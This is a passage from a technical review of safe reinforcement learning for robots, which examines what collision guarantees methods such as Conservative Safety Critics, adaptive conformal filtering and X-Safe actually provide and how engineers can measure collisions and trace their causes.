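Marvel requires the least new data because it reuses the value functions and recordings from offline training. It is suitable when the safety limit applies to average cost and the robot can tolerate a brief spike in that cost. Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration can use any existing policy as its guide, without that policy's value functions, but it needs so many steps that the training should be done in a simulator. When the recordings contain collisions but no successful runs, there is no useful task policy to fine-tune, so Recovery RL is the better starting point.

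An engineer could also combine a recovery policy with a policy that Marvel fine-tunes. However, Marvel's controller sets the penalty based on the costs that occur. If the recovery policy prevented most collisions, the penalty would fall towards zero, and training would do little to stop the task policy from proposing dangerous actions.

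## What can be guaranteed about collisions during training

Before training a robot online, an engineer would like to know the largest number of collisions to expect, but few methods provide that number. Papers describe many of these methods as safe, but the support for that claim ranges from a comparison in a simulator to a mathematical proof.

### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that a method averaged fewer collisions than its competitors in tests. An engineer with a similar robot and task can hope for a similar reduction, but the tests don't guarantee an upper limit on collisions. A second kind of claim bounds the expected cost, which is the average over many attempts. A third bounds the probability that an attempt ends in a collision. The strongest claim is that no collision will happen if certain assumptions hold, for example that the robot's map shows every obstacle.

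A bound on expected cost also limits the probability of a collision, but discounting weakens this limit for later collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the cost. A limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted cost would allow up to 37% of attempts to end in a collision at that step.

The claim also has to cover the policies the robot uses while it trains, and many proofs concern only the final one.

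| Claim | Methods described so far | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer collisions on average in tests | Recovery RL, SQRL, SEVI, Failure-Aware RL | How closely the new robot and task resemble the tests |
| Bounded expected cost | Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration | The learner's own cost, which has no bound |
| Bounded probability of collision | Conservative Safety Critics | Several premises about the critic and the updates |
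| No collision under stated assumptions | DEA-RRL | No randomness, an exact critic and a recovery policy that always finds the way out |

Recovery RL supports only the first claim and does not prove any of the other three for a robot with unknown dynamics. Its risk threshold limits the critic's estimate, but nothing limits how far that estimate is from the true risk or how often the recovery policy fails. Failure-Aware RL has the same limitation because its theorem is about reward, and V-OCBF's barrier has no formal certificate.

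### The failure bound of Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set out to bound the probability of failure after every update of the policy, which is what an engineer needs during training. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − ω, the updated policy satisfies

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\;\le\;\chi+\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

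The left side is the probability that an episode ends in failure, and χ is the limit the engineer chooses. In the main experiments χ was 0.03, or three failures in 100 episodes. The other terms account for errors.

ζ is the sampling error. The program estimates the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes and may see too few failures by luck. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give ζ as shrinking in proportion to 1/N for N samples. A standard bound for independent episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For 100 episodes and 95% confidence it gives 0.12, four times the limit of 0.03.

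Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk that the policy's actions add. The conservative training objective causes this overestimate, which lowers the bound because the robot stays further from danger when the critic overestimates it.

The third term on the right accounts for the change of policy. The program estimates risk in states that the old policy visited, but the new policy may visit others. δ limits how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. $\epsilon_C$ is the average change in risk from acting as the new policy does, in the state where that change is largest.

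This term can be far greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900. If δ is 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the term is 140, which is useless as a limit on a probability unless Δ cancels it. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues replace it with an upper limit of 2. Δ must then exceed 28 to keep the failure probability below χ. No choice of α in the training objective could achieve this, because a critic with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot overestimate the added risk by more than 2. Lowering δ to about 0.000003 would reduce the required Δ to 0.5, but the policy would then hardly change from one update to the next.

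The proof also relies on premises that the algorithm does not always meet. It assumes that every action the robot executes has an estimated risk of at most

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C^{\text{old}}\big)$$

where $\hat V_C^{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If that rate was 0.01, χ is 0.03 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above χ, the threshold is negative, and no estimate of a probability can be that low. The program then executes the sampled action with the lowest estimate anyway. This is a sensible thing to do, but it breaks the premise. The first round has the same problem, because the program initially sets $\hat V_C^{\text{old}}$ equal to χ, which makes the threshold exactly zero.

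The proof also assumes that Δ is positive. Conservative training is meant to ensure this, but a neural network that has seen few failures can still underestimate risk. Finally, the proof uses an existing inequality for discounted costs, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret the result as a probability, which is usually higher than the discounted cost.

### Failures with the limit set to zero

In the simulated tests, lowering χ reduced failures but made the reward rise more slowly. Some failures remained even with χ at 0, mainly because of the critic's errors early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say their theory cannot account for these errors precisely, and that a bound on the probability of failure still allows some failures. Another possible reason is that, by its formula, the threshold can never be above zero when χ is 0, so almost every action the robot executed must have failed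 the test that the proof relies on.

They also point out that training entirely online cannot avoid every failure. Offline data removes this obstacle. Their algorithm can start with such data in its buffer, which should make the early errors smaller, but the theorem still depends on its other premises.

A separate theorem concerns the total number of failures. If the engineer lowers χ in proportion to 1/√t during training, the total after T steps grows at most in proportion to

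$$\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Training for four times as many steps then doubles the bound. An arm with continuous positions and commands has infinitely many states and actions, however, so the formula gives it no finite limit.

### How a small probability adds up

Even a valid bound on the probability of a collision per episode allows many collisions, because training takes many episodes. If each episode has an independent 1% chance of a collision, 500 episodes lead to 5 collisions on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

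| Collision probability per episode | Expected collisions in 500 episodes | Chance of at least one | Collision-free episodes needed to show the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% | about 30,000 |

The last column gives the number of episodes an engineer must run to support such a rate with 95% confidence. A robot with a 1% collision rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a collision, so 299 collision-free episodes are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. If one collision happens during the test, the engineer needs 473 episodes instead. At one minute per episode, 300 episodes take five hours and 30,000 take about three weeks of continuous operation.

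This test works only if the policy stays fixed. If training continues, 300 episodes without a collision put an upper bound on the average collision rate of the policies the robot has already used, but the next update creates an untested policy. An engineer could freeze and retest the policy after every update, but the tests would soon take far longer than the training.

If collisions come in clusters, for example because a sensor drifts for an afternoon, the expected number is still 5, but the chance of having none is higher than if episodes were independent. If the rate changes during training, the expected total is the sum of the per-episode rates. A rate that falls steadily from 5% to zero over 500 episodes gives an expected total of about 12 collisions, most of them early.

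### Conformal prediction

Direct testing of this kind measures the whole system's collision rate. Conformal prediction instead measures how large a model's errors tend to be and adds a safety margin based on them.

Suppose a network predicts how much clearance an arm will have after its next move. An engineer sets aside 99 recorded moves that the network has not trained on. For each move, the engineer subtracts the actual clearance from the predicted clearance to find how much the network overestimated it. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 3 cm, the robot subtracts 3 cm from every future prediction. When the network predicts 10 cm, the robot treats the clearance as 7 cm.

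With this margin, the actual clearance is at least as large as the robot expects in 95% of new cases, provided the new error comes from the same source as the other 99. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, because a less accurate network gets a larger margin.

The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. It also holds only on average across all situations. A network could be wrong in most cases near obstacles and still meet the 95% target by being right in open space, where the arm spends most of its time.

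In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) apply the method to planning from camera images. Their world model predicts the next latent state, and conformal prediction sets the size of a region around it that should contain the true one. A plan with T steps gives the model T chances to be wrong, so they divide the permitted error probability by T. If the total is 5% and the plan has 20 steps, the true state may fall outside the region with a probability of at most 0.25% at each step. The calibration data must then contain at least 399 transitions, because with fewer the formula gives an infinitely large region. The planner looks for a route on which the whole region stays clear of violations at every step.

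The result is a bound on probability, and it holds only if the planner's errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues state this condition and try to meet it by recording calibration data from varied starting states and goals. They also keep the plan within the part of the latent space that the calibration data covers.

### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Online training violates exchangeability because it changes the policy, which changes the states the robot visits. Suppose the engineer calibrated the 3 cm margin while the arm moved slowly through the middle of the workspace. After some updates, the task policy moves the arm faster and closer to the obstacles, where the network is often wrong by 5 cm. The errors measured during calibration no longer represent the new ones, so the 95% guarantee stops holding without warning.

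Even a fixed policy poses a problem, because consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other and their order matters. An engineer can avoid this by treating each episode as one case and using its largest error. However, the episodes must be independent and the policy must stay the same, which again rules out training. The margin can also change the data, because a larger margin keeps the arm away from obstacles and the robot visits different states from those in the calibration set.

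One response is to train a policy offline, then cautiously tune only a small set of parameters once the robot is in use, as Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) do in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This gives up much of the improvement online training could bring.

### Adaptive conformal filtering

The alternative is to keep adjusting the margin as errors occur. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this for a filter that uses a learned reachability value. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), works as follows:

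1. The filter estimates the safety value of the task policy's proposed action.
2. It subtracts a margin q, which is a quantile of its past errors.
3. If the result is high enough, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, a learned safe policy takes over.
4. After the step, the filter uses the new camera image to calculate what its estimate should have been.
5. It records by how much the estimate was too optimistic, and adjusts the quantile.

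The adjustment follows the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

α is the error rate the engineer will accept, and λ is the step size. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the (1 − $\alpha_{t+1}$) quantile of the past errors, so lowering $\alpha_{t+1}$ widens it.

In their experiments with a simulated car, Huriot and colleagues set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. Every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and every correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so four correct predictions offset one miss. If more than one prediction in five is a miss, $\alpha_t$ keeps falling until the margin becomes infinite. The safe policy then takes over, and no further miss is possible until $\alpha_t$ recovers. The rule therefore forces the average towards one miss in five, whatever causes the misses.

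After T steps, the average differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

If $\alpha_1$ is 0.2, this is 0.017 after 1,000 steps, and the filter could be too optimistic at up to 217 of those steps without breaking the guarantee. After 20 steps it is 0.85, which restricts nothing. The misses can also all occur in a row, so the bound does not limit the chance of a miss at any particular step.

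The bound does not need exchangeable errors, so it would still hold while a policy is learning. However, it applies to the difference between the filter's estimate and a later estimate from the same network, which is less useful than a bound on collisions. If the network fails to detect a glass door at both steps, the two estimates agree and the filter registers no error. The method also does not certify the safe policy that takes over. For these reasons, Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

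The ACoFi experiments used task policies that had already finished training. In a harder driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, the learned safety value was in the unsafe range for 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter and 140 with a fixed threshold. ACoFi, which adapts the threshold, reduced this to 20 steps with α at 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Adapting the threshold helped as measured by the learned safety value, but the results do not include a count of physical collisions.

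The adjustment rule also responds to a scrape and a crash in the same way. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) replace $\text{err}_t$ with $\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c)$, where c rates the severity of the violation from 0 to 1. A severe violation therefore widens the margin much more than a slight one. They prove that the long-run share of steps in violation is at most α and that the average severity per step is at most α/β. With α at 0.1 and β at 10, the average severity would be at most 0.01.

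In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, with α at 0.1, violations occurred in 1.5% of steps under Wu and colleagues' method, compared with 6.0% under the standard rule. The proof assumes that the robot always has an action whose predicted safety exceeds the margin, however wide the margin becomes. Wu and colleagues expect a backup such as emergency braking to provide one, but a robot in a dead end has no such action.

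### Checks that work for any policy

All these bounds become harder to maintain when the policy changes, because they depend on data about what the policy does. A safeguard that checks each action against known geometry and dynamics avoids this problem.

Suppose a mobile robot knows where the obstacles are, travels at 0.5 m/s, reacts within 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 5 cm before the brakes engage and another 6 cm while stopping. With 2 cm added for errors in its position, it needs about 13 cm of clearance. Before each action, the safeguard calculates where the robot would be afterwards and whether it could still stop in time from there. If not, the robot brakes immediately. Braking is certain to work because the previous check confirmed that the robot could stop from its present position.

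An engineer can repeat this argument from one step to the next to show that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. This is a simple form of reachability analysis. It supports the strongest of the four claims, and it holds for both untrained and trained policies because it makes no assumption about which actions the policy proposes. It assumes that the map is complete, the obstacles stay still and the brakes perform as specified, which they might not on a wet floor.

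Arms are harder to check because every joint can move and each link can hit something. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) compares its safeguard with an earlier one, RAIL, which calculates reachability using a simplified model of the arm. RAIL has a formal guarantee, but in the paper's simulated test of it, the arm was in collision in 0.8% of time steps. The paper does not explain these collisions. Either the test violated one of RAIL's assumptions or it counted contacts that the guarantee does not cover.

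### Action masking with X-Safe

X-Safe needs a model of the scene and a program that can tell whether a given set of joint angles would cause a collision. Physics simulators such as MuJoCo include such a program. The method needs no recorded collisions and does not train a safety critic. Before each move, it finds a safe region of joint angles around the arm's present position:

1. It starts with a box containing every position the arm could reach in one step.
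2. It draws 1,024 random positions from the box, adds a few around the intended move, and checks them all for collisions.
3. If too many collide, it searches between a colliding position and the arm's present one for the last free point. It cuts the region off there with a flat boundary.
4. It repeats the sampling and cutting up to 12 times, until a statistical test accepts the region.

Action masking then restricts the policy to this region. X-Safe keeps the direction of the proposed action but shortens it. If the edge of the box is 3 units away in that direction and the edge of the safe region is 1 unit away, X-Safe divides the action's length by three. It shortens even actions that were already safe, which slows the arm near obstacles. Projection, the usual alternative, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Beaudin and colleagues avoid it because it would put every corrected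 action on the edge of the safe region, right next to a collision.

If no region passes the test, the arm moves towards the centre of the last candidate region. When Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead, the success rate in simulation fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of a region's volume is in collision. This limits each action's chance of collision to 2% only if the policy picks its actions evenly from the region. A task policy that has learned to take shortcuts may head straight for the unsafe 2%. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption of even selection reasonable, partly because the extra samples cover the intended path, but they call for more tests of it. If actions were chosen evenly, a 2% chance of collision per action would still give an 87% chance of at least one collision in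 100 actions.

The theorem also requires at least $2\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\tau^2)$ samples. This is about 2,120 for the paper's settings of δ = 0.005, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.5, assuming the natural logarithm, as is usual in such bounds. The experiments used 1,024 random samples, so the theorem does not strictly support the confidence stated for them.

The measured results were much better than the bound:

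| Test | Safeguard | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Franka arm, 200 episodes | none | 73.3% | 31.3% of time steps |
| | RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% of time steps |
| | X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% of time steps |
| Real xArm7 with an unfamiliar obstacle, 25 runs | none | 52% | in every run |
| | X-Safe | 44% | none |

The text of the paper gives 0.02% instead of 0.04% for X-Safe in simulation, but both figures are far below 2%. On the real arm, X-Safe lengthened successful runs from 54 to 97 seconds. Twenty-five runs without a collision put the collision rate below about 11% with 95% confidence, so the robot could still collide once in ten attempts.

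Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe only on policies that had finished training, and they suggest training with it in place as future work. The calculation of the safe region does not depend on how the policy was trained, so X-Safe should also work during online training. It is unsuitable around people or other moving obstacles because it assumes the scene hardly changes while the arm moves.

### What RLPD-GX has to know in advance

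A recent offline-to-online method makes the strongest claim in its title. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, present RLPD-GX, which combines a learner that explores freely with a guardian that corrects its actions. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, describe the mechanism in an earlier version. The guardian relies on a rule g(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is permissible in state s and 0 if it is not. It replaces each forbidden action with the closest permissible one:

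$$a^{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\,:\,g(s,a')=1}\|a'-a\|^2$$

Beaudin and colleagues chose to avoid this projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that such filters are widely used.

The robot executes only actions that the rule allows, so it cannot break the rule. Whether it can collide depends entirely on the rule. In the 2025 version, somebody must supply g before training. The learner does not work it out from the offline data, even though the title of the 2026 version refers to data-driven safety enforcement.

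A correct rule for preventing collisions would be difficult to write. It must account for where the obstacles are, how the robot moves, and what each action will lead to. Once the simulated car that cannot brake is 40 cm from an obstacle, it can no longer turn away, so no permissible action remains and the projection has no solution. The rule must therefore forbid driving straight ahead while the car can still turn away, and finding the last point at which it can do so requires a reachability calculation. An engineer who can write such a rule has already solved the problem that a safety critic is meant to solve.

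Cai and colleagues prove that each round of value learning, when restricted to the actions g permits, shrinks the difference between any two Q-functions by at least the factor γ, so repeated rounds lead to a single correct Q-function. This is useful for stable learning, but the theorem doesn't show that the robot will avoid collisions. It would hold even if g permitted every action, including driving into a wall, so the absence of collisions is an assumption about g.

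Cai and colleagues' main experiments tested RLPD-GX on 26 Atari video games, so they also involved no collisions between physical objects. They consider the games' built-in rules, such as penalties for losing a life, well suited to studying safety. RLPD-GX's average score was 45% higher than that of earlier hybrid methods, which is evidence about learning speed.

RLPD-GX also stores the executed action in its buffer, not the proposed one. Without Recovery RL's action relabelling, the learner might keep proposing the same forbidden shortcut while the guardian keeps correcting it.

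### Speed and force limits outside the learner

Limits on speed and force do not require knowing where the obstacles are, so they still work when the engineer cannot supply a reliable map or rule. They limit the damage from collisions but do not prevent them. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a 5 kg arm segment carries 2.5 J at 1 m/s but only 0.16 J at 0.25 m/s.

Limits on the arm's force and speed belong in the motor controller, where policy updates cannot change them. In SRL-VIC, for example, an engineer could let the task policy choose the arm's stiffness while the controller caps the stiffness and the distance between the arm and its target. Together, these caps would limit how hard the arm can press once it is at rest against a wall. The first impact can exceed that force, so the arm also needs a speed limit.

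Such caps are easier to verify than a learned critic. An engineer can drive the arm into a force sensor at the highest permitted speed and measure the force, and the measurement stays valid for that movement and contact surface even as the policy changes. However, the caps slow training and make some tasks impossible. In the SRL-VIC experiments, for example, the soft arm got stuck at the heavy balls.

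## Measuring the reduction in collisions and finding the cause of those that remain

No theorem gives a useful limit on collisions for a robot that relies on a learned safety critic, so engineers have to measure how many collisions the critic prevents. The result depends on what they hold constant in the comparison and which collisions they count.

### A fair comparison

Every method should start from the same offline data, train for the same number of online steps and receive the same amount of tuning. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same recordings to every method with a safety critic, but they tuned γ_risk and the risk threshold for Recovery RL and then used those values for the competitors too. This kept the critic's training identical, but a competitor might have done better with other values.

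On the real arm, Li and colleagues compared Failure-Aware RL with Uni-O4, which has no component that learns from recorded failures or escapes. The 73.1% reduction in failures therefore reflects both the extra recordings and the method. Comparing Failure-Aware RL with a version of Uni-O4 that has a collision penalty trained on the same recordings would help separate their effects.

Training every method for the same number of steps, rather than episodes, makes it fairer to compare how well they learn, because a collision often ends the episode. If every method trains for 500 episodes, the one that collides most has the shortest episodes and the least experience. With 100,000 steps each, that method goes through more episodes and has more chances to collide. The engineer can then report collisions both per episode and per 1,000 steps.

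Training also depends on random numbers, so each method needs several runs with different seeds. Shithil and Liu trained each method five times in simulation and in three sessions on the real arm. They counted unsafe events over each whole session, then tested the final policy separately in 50 runs. Three sessions are only enough to detect large differences. The conventional critic had 35 ± 3 unsafe events per session and SEVI without its uncertainty check had 32 ± 5, which are too close to tell apart. Full SEVI had 15 ± 4, which is clearly lower.

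Starting both methods from identical states removes another source of luck. Chen and Nan (2026) did this in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, running 150 simulated manipulation tasks with and without a safety filter on a trained policy. Eight tasks succeeded only with the filter, and none succeeded only without it. However, they trained the filter for these tasks with one seed, so another training run might give a different result.

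### Collisions, severity, interventions and success

These four results need separate columns because a method can improve one at the expense of another. Chen and Nan also tested Recovery RL in the same manipulation tasks. With a risk threshold of 0.5, 6% of attempts had a collision, but none succeeded. With a threshold of 0.8, 92% succeeded, but 97% had a collision. They changed the threshold without retraining, so a retrained version might do better.

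Collisions can be measured by the share of attempts with any collision or by the average number of collisions per attempt, and one can fall while the other rises. In Chen and Nan's medium-sized maze, Recovery RL lowered the share from 58.7% to 40.7%, but the average rose from 8.6 to 9.6 because attempts with at least one collision now had about 24 collisions instead of 15. The share matters more for a vase that breaks at the first touch, and the total matters more for gradual wear.

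Assessing severity requires measuring each collision, such as by its peak force, and recording the type of failure. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes tests on a robot that could exceed its joint limits or fall over. Without a filter, 79% of runs ended in a joint violation. Filters greatly reduced these violations, but 42–53% of runs then ended in a fall. Counting only joint violations would have shown a large improvement, even though the median run lasted 10 to 11 seconds with every controller.

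The intervention rate measures how much the robot depends on its recovery policy. If the rate falls during training while collisions stay low, the task policy is probably learning to avoid danger by itself. *SafeExplorer* tests this more directly by freezing the final task policy and running it with recovery switched off. An engineer should run this test in simulation or with soft obstacles, because the recovery policy no longer protects the robot.

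### Why a single ratio misleads

Thananjeyan and colleagues combined successes and violations into one score:

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

A run with 400 successes and 9 collisions scores 401/10 = 40.1. A run with 40 successes and no collisions scores 41/1 = 41, so it ranks higher even though the robot completed the task a tenth as often. One more collision would lower the first run's score to 36.5 but halve the second's to 20.5.

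The score also depends on the length of training. If the first robot completes another 400 attempts without a collision, its score roughly doubles to 80.1, although its early training was no safer. A single run without collisions can also distort the average over seeds. Suppose nine runs each have 400 successes and 9 collisions, and a tenth has 400 successes and no collisions. The tenth run scores 401 and raises the average from 40 to 76.

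Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this ratio, but they also plotted successes and violations separately, so readers can see how each affects it. Their reward curves need more careful interpretation because they leave out episodes with violations, and so show only how well each method did in the episodes without them.

*SafeExplorer* uses a better single measure, the number of falls before the average reward first reaches a set level and stays there. It reports this number for seven reward levels and lists runs that never reach a level as unsolved. If the measure counted collisions instead of falls, a robot that avoided them by doing almost nothing would be listed as unsolved and could not win the comparison.

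### Counting the collisions that produced the data

All these measures leave out collisions that happen before online training starts. Suppose a robot would have 100 collisions without offline data. An engineer arranges 60 deliberate collisions to train a safety critic, and the robot then has 27 online. Counting only the online collisions gives a 73% reduction, but the full count is 87, a reduction of 13%. With more than 73 deliberate collisions and the same 27 online, the total would have exceeded 100.

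This calculation counts a slow, supervised bump the same as a full-speed crash. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at half speed has a quarter of the energy. The table weights the deliberate collisions by energy and assumes that all online collisions happen at full speed. It also shows the result if five tasks use the same recordings, each with the same drop from 100 to 27.

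| Case | Without offline data | Deliberate | Online | Total with offline data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, all collisions equal | 100 | 60 | 27 | 87 | 13% |
| One task, deliberate collisions at half speed | 100 | 15 | 27 | 42 | 58% |
| One task, deliberate collisions at quarter speed | 100 | 3.75 | 27 | 30.75 | 69% |
| Five tasks, all collisions equal | 500 | 60 | 135 | 195 | 61% |

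Energy is only a rough guide to harm, because a slow bump may do no damage, while a gripper that slowly crushes a cable can ruin it. A critic trained on slow recordings may learn a stopping distance that is too short for a faster robot. The calculation for five tasks assumes that the recordings help each task equally, which is plausible only if the obstacles stay the same.

Published results rarely give enough information to count every unsafe event, including those that occurred while the offline data was being collected. Shithil and Liu's real-robot experiment comes close. Their method reduced unsafe events from 56 per session without recovery to 15. However, they set its thresholds using 50 failed runs recorded beforehand, and also trained the critic on recorded failures. If each of those 50 runs involved one unsafe event on the robot, the total after one session would be at least 65,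 more than the 56 without recovery. After two sessions using the same recordings, the total would be at least 80, compared with 112 without recovery.

Components that an engineer takes from elsewhere may also have caused collisions while they were being prepared. *SafeExplorer* states openly that its headline collision counts assume a recovery controller already exists. An engineer can include the earlier collisions by plotting task success against total collisions and starting each curve at the number that occurred during preparation.

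### Which policy was in control at the collision

To reduce the remaining collisions, the engineer first needs to know whether the safety critic flagged a risk. For both kinds of recovery policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the policy was already active when a violation happened.

| Task | Active at the violation: single-action recovery policy | Active at the violation: planning recovery policy |
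|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical da Vinci robot | 0% | not tested |

On the da Vinci robot, the task policy was in control at every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them. The critic must have given each final action a value of 0.05 or less, because that was the threshold. With γ_risk at 0.55, an action certain to cause a collision at the next step should have a value of 0.55. Its estimates were therefore at least 11 times too low, unless the arm hit the obstacle only because its cables moved it further than commanded. With an error this large, the engineer should improve the critic before adjusting the threshold.

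In Object Extraction, the critic had nearly always raised an alarm before the block toppled. Thananjeyan and colleagues count late warnings as recovery errors, so their figure does not show whether the recovery policy had enough time to prevent the collision. An engineer can find out in a simulator by restoring the state in which the recovery policy took over and trying many action sequences from there. If one of them avoids the collision, the recovery policy chose badly, but if none does, the warning probably came too late.

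These percentages describe only the collisions that remained, and the da Vinci figure comes from just three training runs. An engineer who wants the same breakdown should log the proposed action, the executed action, the critic's estimate and which policy was in control at every step. Raw force readings and images from the few seconds before each collision are also worth keeping.

### Sensing errors

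Checking the sensors first makes sense, because wrong labels would mislead every later diagnosis. A jump in force or motor current with no collision label suggests a missed collision, and a collision label with no visible contact on video suggests a false positive. Thananjeyan and colleagues ignored the small errors in the da Vinci robot's reported tip position.

Missed collisions can also bias a comparison between methods. Suppose a detector registers 90% of hard blows but only half of light touches. One method causes 40 hard blows and another causes 40 light touches. The detector registers 36 and 20, so the second method appears to have 44% fewer collisions, although both caused 40.

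To correct the collision labels, a person can review a random sample of episodes on video, including some without a recorded collision, and then retrain the critic. This takes hours of work. A separate force sensor reduces the amount of video to review, but it also has to be calibrated.

Inconsistent definitions cause similar trouble. Chen and Nan give 2 cm as the collision threshold for a simulated Panda arm and report no collisions with their filter, but they also report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 mm, which is below that threshold. Both results can be right only if Chen and Nan measured distance differently for each.

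### Unfamiliar states

If the sensors were right and the critic's estimate was low, the robot may have been in a situation the recordings did not cover. The engineer can measure the distance from each state and action to the nearest recorded one. If this distance was unusually large for most collisions, missing data is the likely cause.

Shithil and Liu tested how well two critics flag failing runs when the scene changes, by adding distracting objects and rearranging the cables around the USB socket. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing runs that a critic flags and the share of safe runs that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The conventional critic fell from 0.70 in familiar scenes to 0.58 in changed ones, while SEVI's critic, which also checks its own uncertainty, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. In the changed scenes, SEVI's critic still missed 43% of failing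 runs and flagged 9% of safe ones.

An uncertainty check therefore only partly solves the problem, and it blocks some harmless exploration. The alternative is to record more data in the unfamiliar region, which requires causing more failures deliberately. When Shithil and Liu trained their critic on 10%, 50% and then all of 200 recordings from one failure region, its uncertainty there fell each time.

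### A critic outdated by the task policy

A critic's estimates can also become wrong in familiar places because the task policy has changed. If the task policy learns to move faster past an obstacle, an estimate of collision risk based on its earlier behavior may be too low.

If this is the cause, the critic is still accurate on the original recordings but underestimates risk in recent episodes. The engineer can check this by taking all recent steps with an estimate near 0.1 and averaging the discounted collision outcomes that followed. If the critic is accurate, the average should also be near 0.1. Collisions that cluster soon after policy updates are also evidence of this cause.

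Updating the critic with new data is the obvious remedy, but it may leave fewer recorded collisions in each batch. In Object Extraction, 363 of the 20,000 offline transitions contained a violation, so a batch of 1,000 initially had about 18. After 80,000 further steps without a violation, it would have fewer than 4. Thananjeyan and colleagues give a replay buffer size of 100,000 transitions for their manipulation tasks. If the safety buffer is that size, it would be full by then, and new transitions would start to overwrite the offline ones.

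Chen and Nan prevent this by including a fixed share of offline data in every batch. They also calculate the critic's target from the action that their filter would let the robot execute next. This keeps the estimates consistent with current behaviour, but the program has to simulate the filter's decision for every training example. DEA-RRL avoids the problem because its critic's estimates are for the case where the recovery policy takes over, so changing the task policy does not affect them.

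### Moving obstacles

When an obstacle moves, the same robot position and action can be safe in one episode and end in a collision in the next. This pattern in the logs distinguishes moving obstacles from fixed hazards that the recordings missed. Recovery RL suggests that the effect of moving obstacles can be large. With a moving arm in the Object Extraction workspace, the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was inactive rose from 2% to 73% for the planning version.

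A single image does not show which way an obstacle is moving, so the critic needs its velocity or several recent images. Predicting the motion explicitly can also help. Li and colleagues' world model did this for a rolling ball. The engineer also has to record collisions at many obstacle positions and speeds, which requires more data than a fixed scene.

Slow sensing limits any such predictor. Li and colleagues' camera system updates five times a second, so an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm between updates. A 10 cm safety margin would compensate, but it would also keep the robot out of narrow gaps it could otherwise use.

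### Worn or changed hardware

A stretched cable or worn gear changes the movement that a command produces. The engineer can detect this by running the same short test motion every day and comparing the measured path with the first day's. A growing difference suggests that the hardware is the cause, particularly if collisions increase while the task policy is frozen.

Repair and recalibration are the direct remedies, but training has to stop for them. A filter can also respond to the errors automatically. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that compares the latent state its world model predicted with the state it infers from the latest observation. It uses recent differences to construct a set of plausible errors, then acts on the lowest safety value in that set. The robot therefore becomes more cautious as the predictions get worse, which protects it but slows it down. The method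 addresses world-model errors in general, which could include those caused by wear.

Sudden disturbances are a related problem. Chen and Nan pushed a simulated robot towards danger for five steps, during which their filter had no control. The filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 78% to 66%, a much smaller drop than the one from 65% to 41% in ordinary runs in the same maze.

A new arm changes the robot more than wear does, and Tabbara and colleagues' filter prevented fewer collisions on robots that were not in its training data. After replacing an arm or gripper, the engineer should expect to record new data and retrain the critic.

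### Late warnings and failed recoveries

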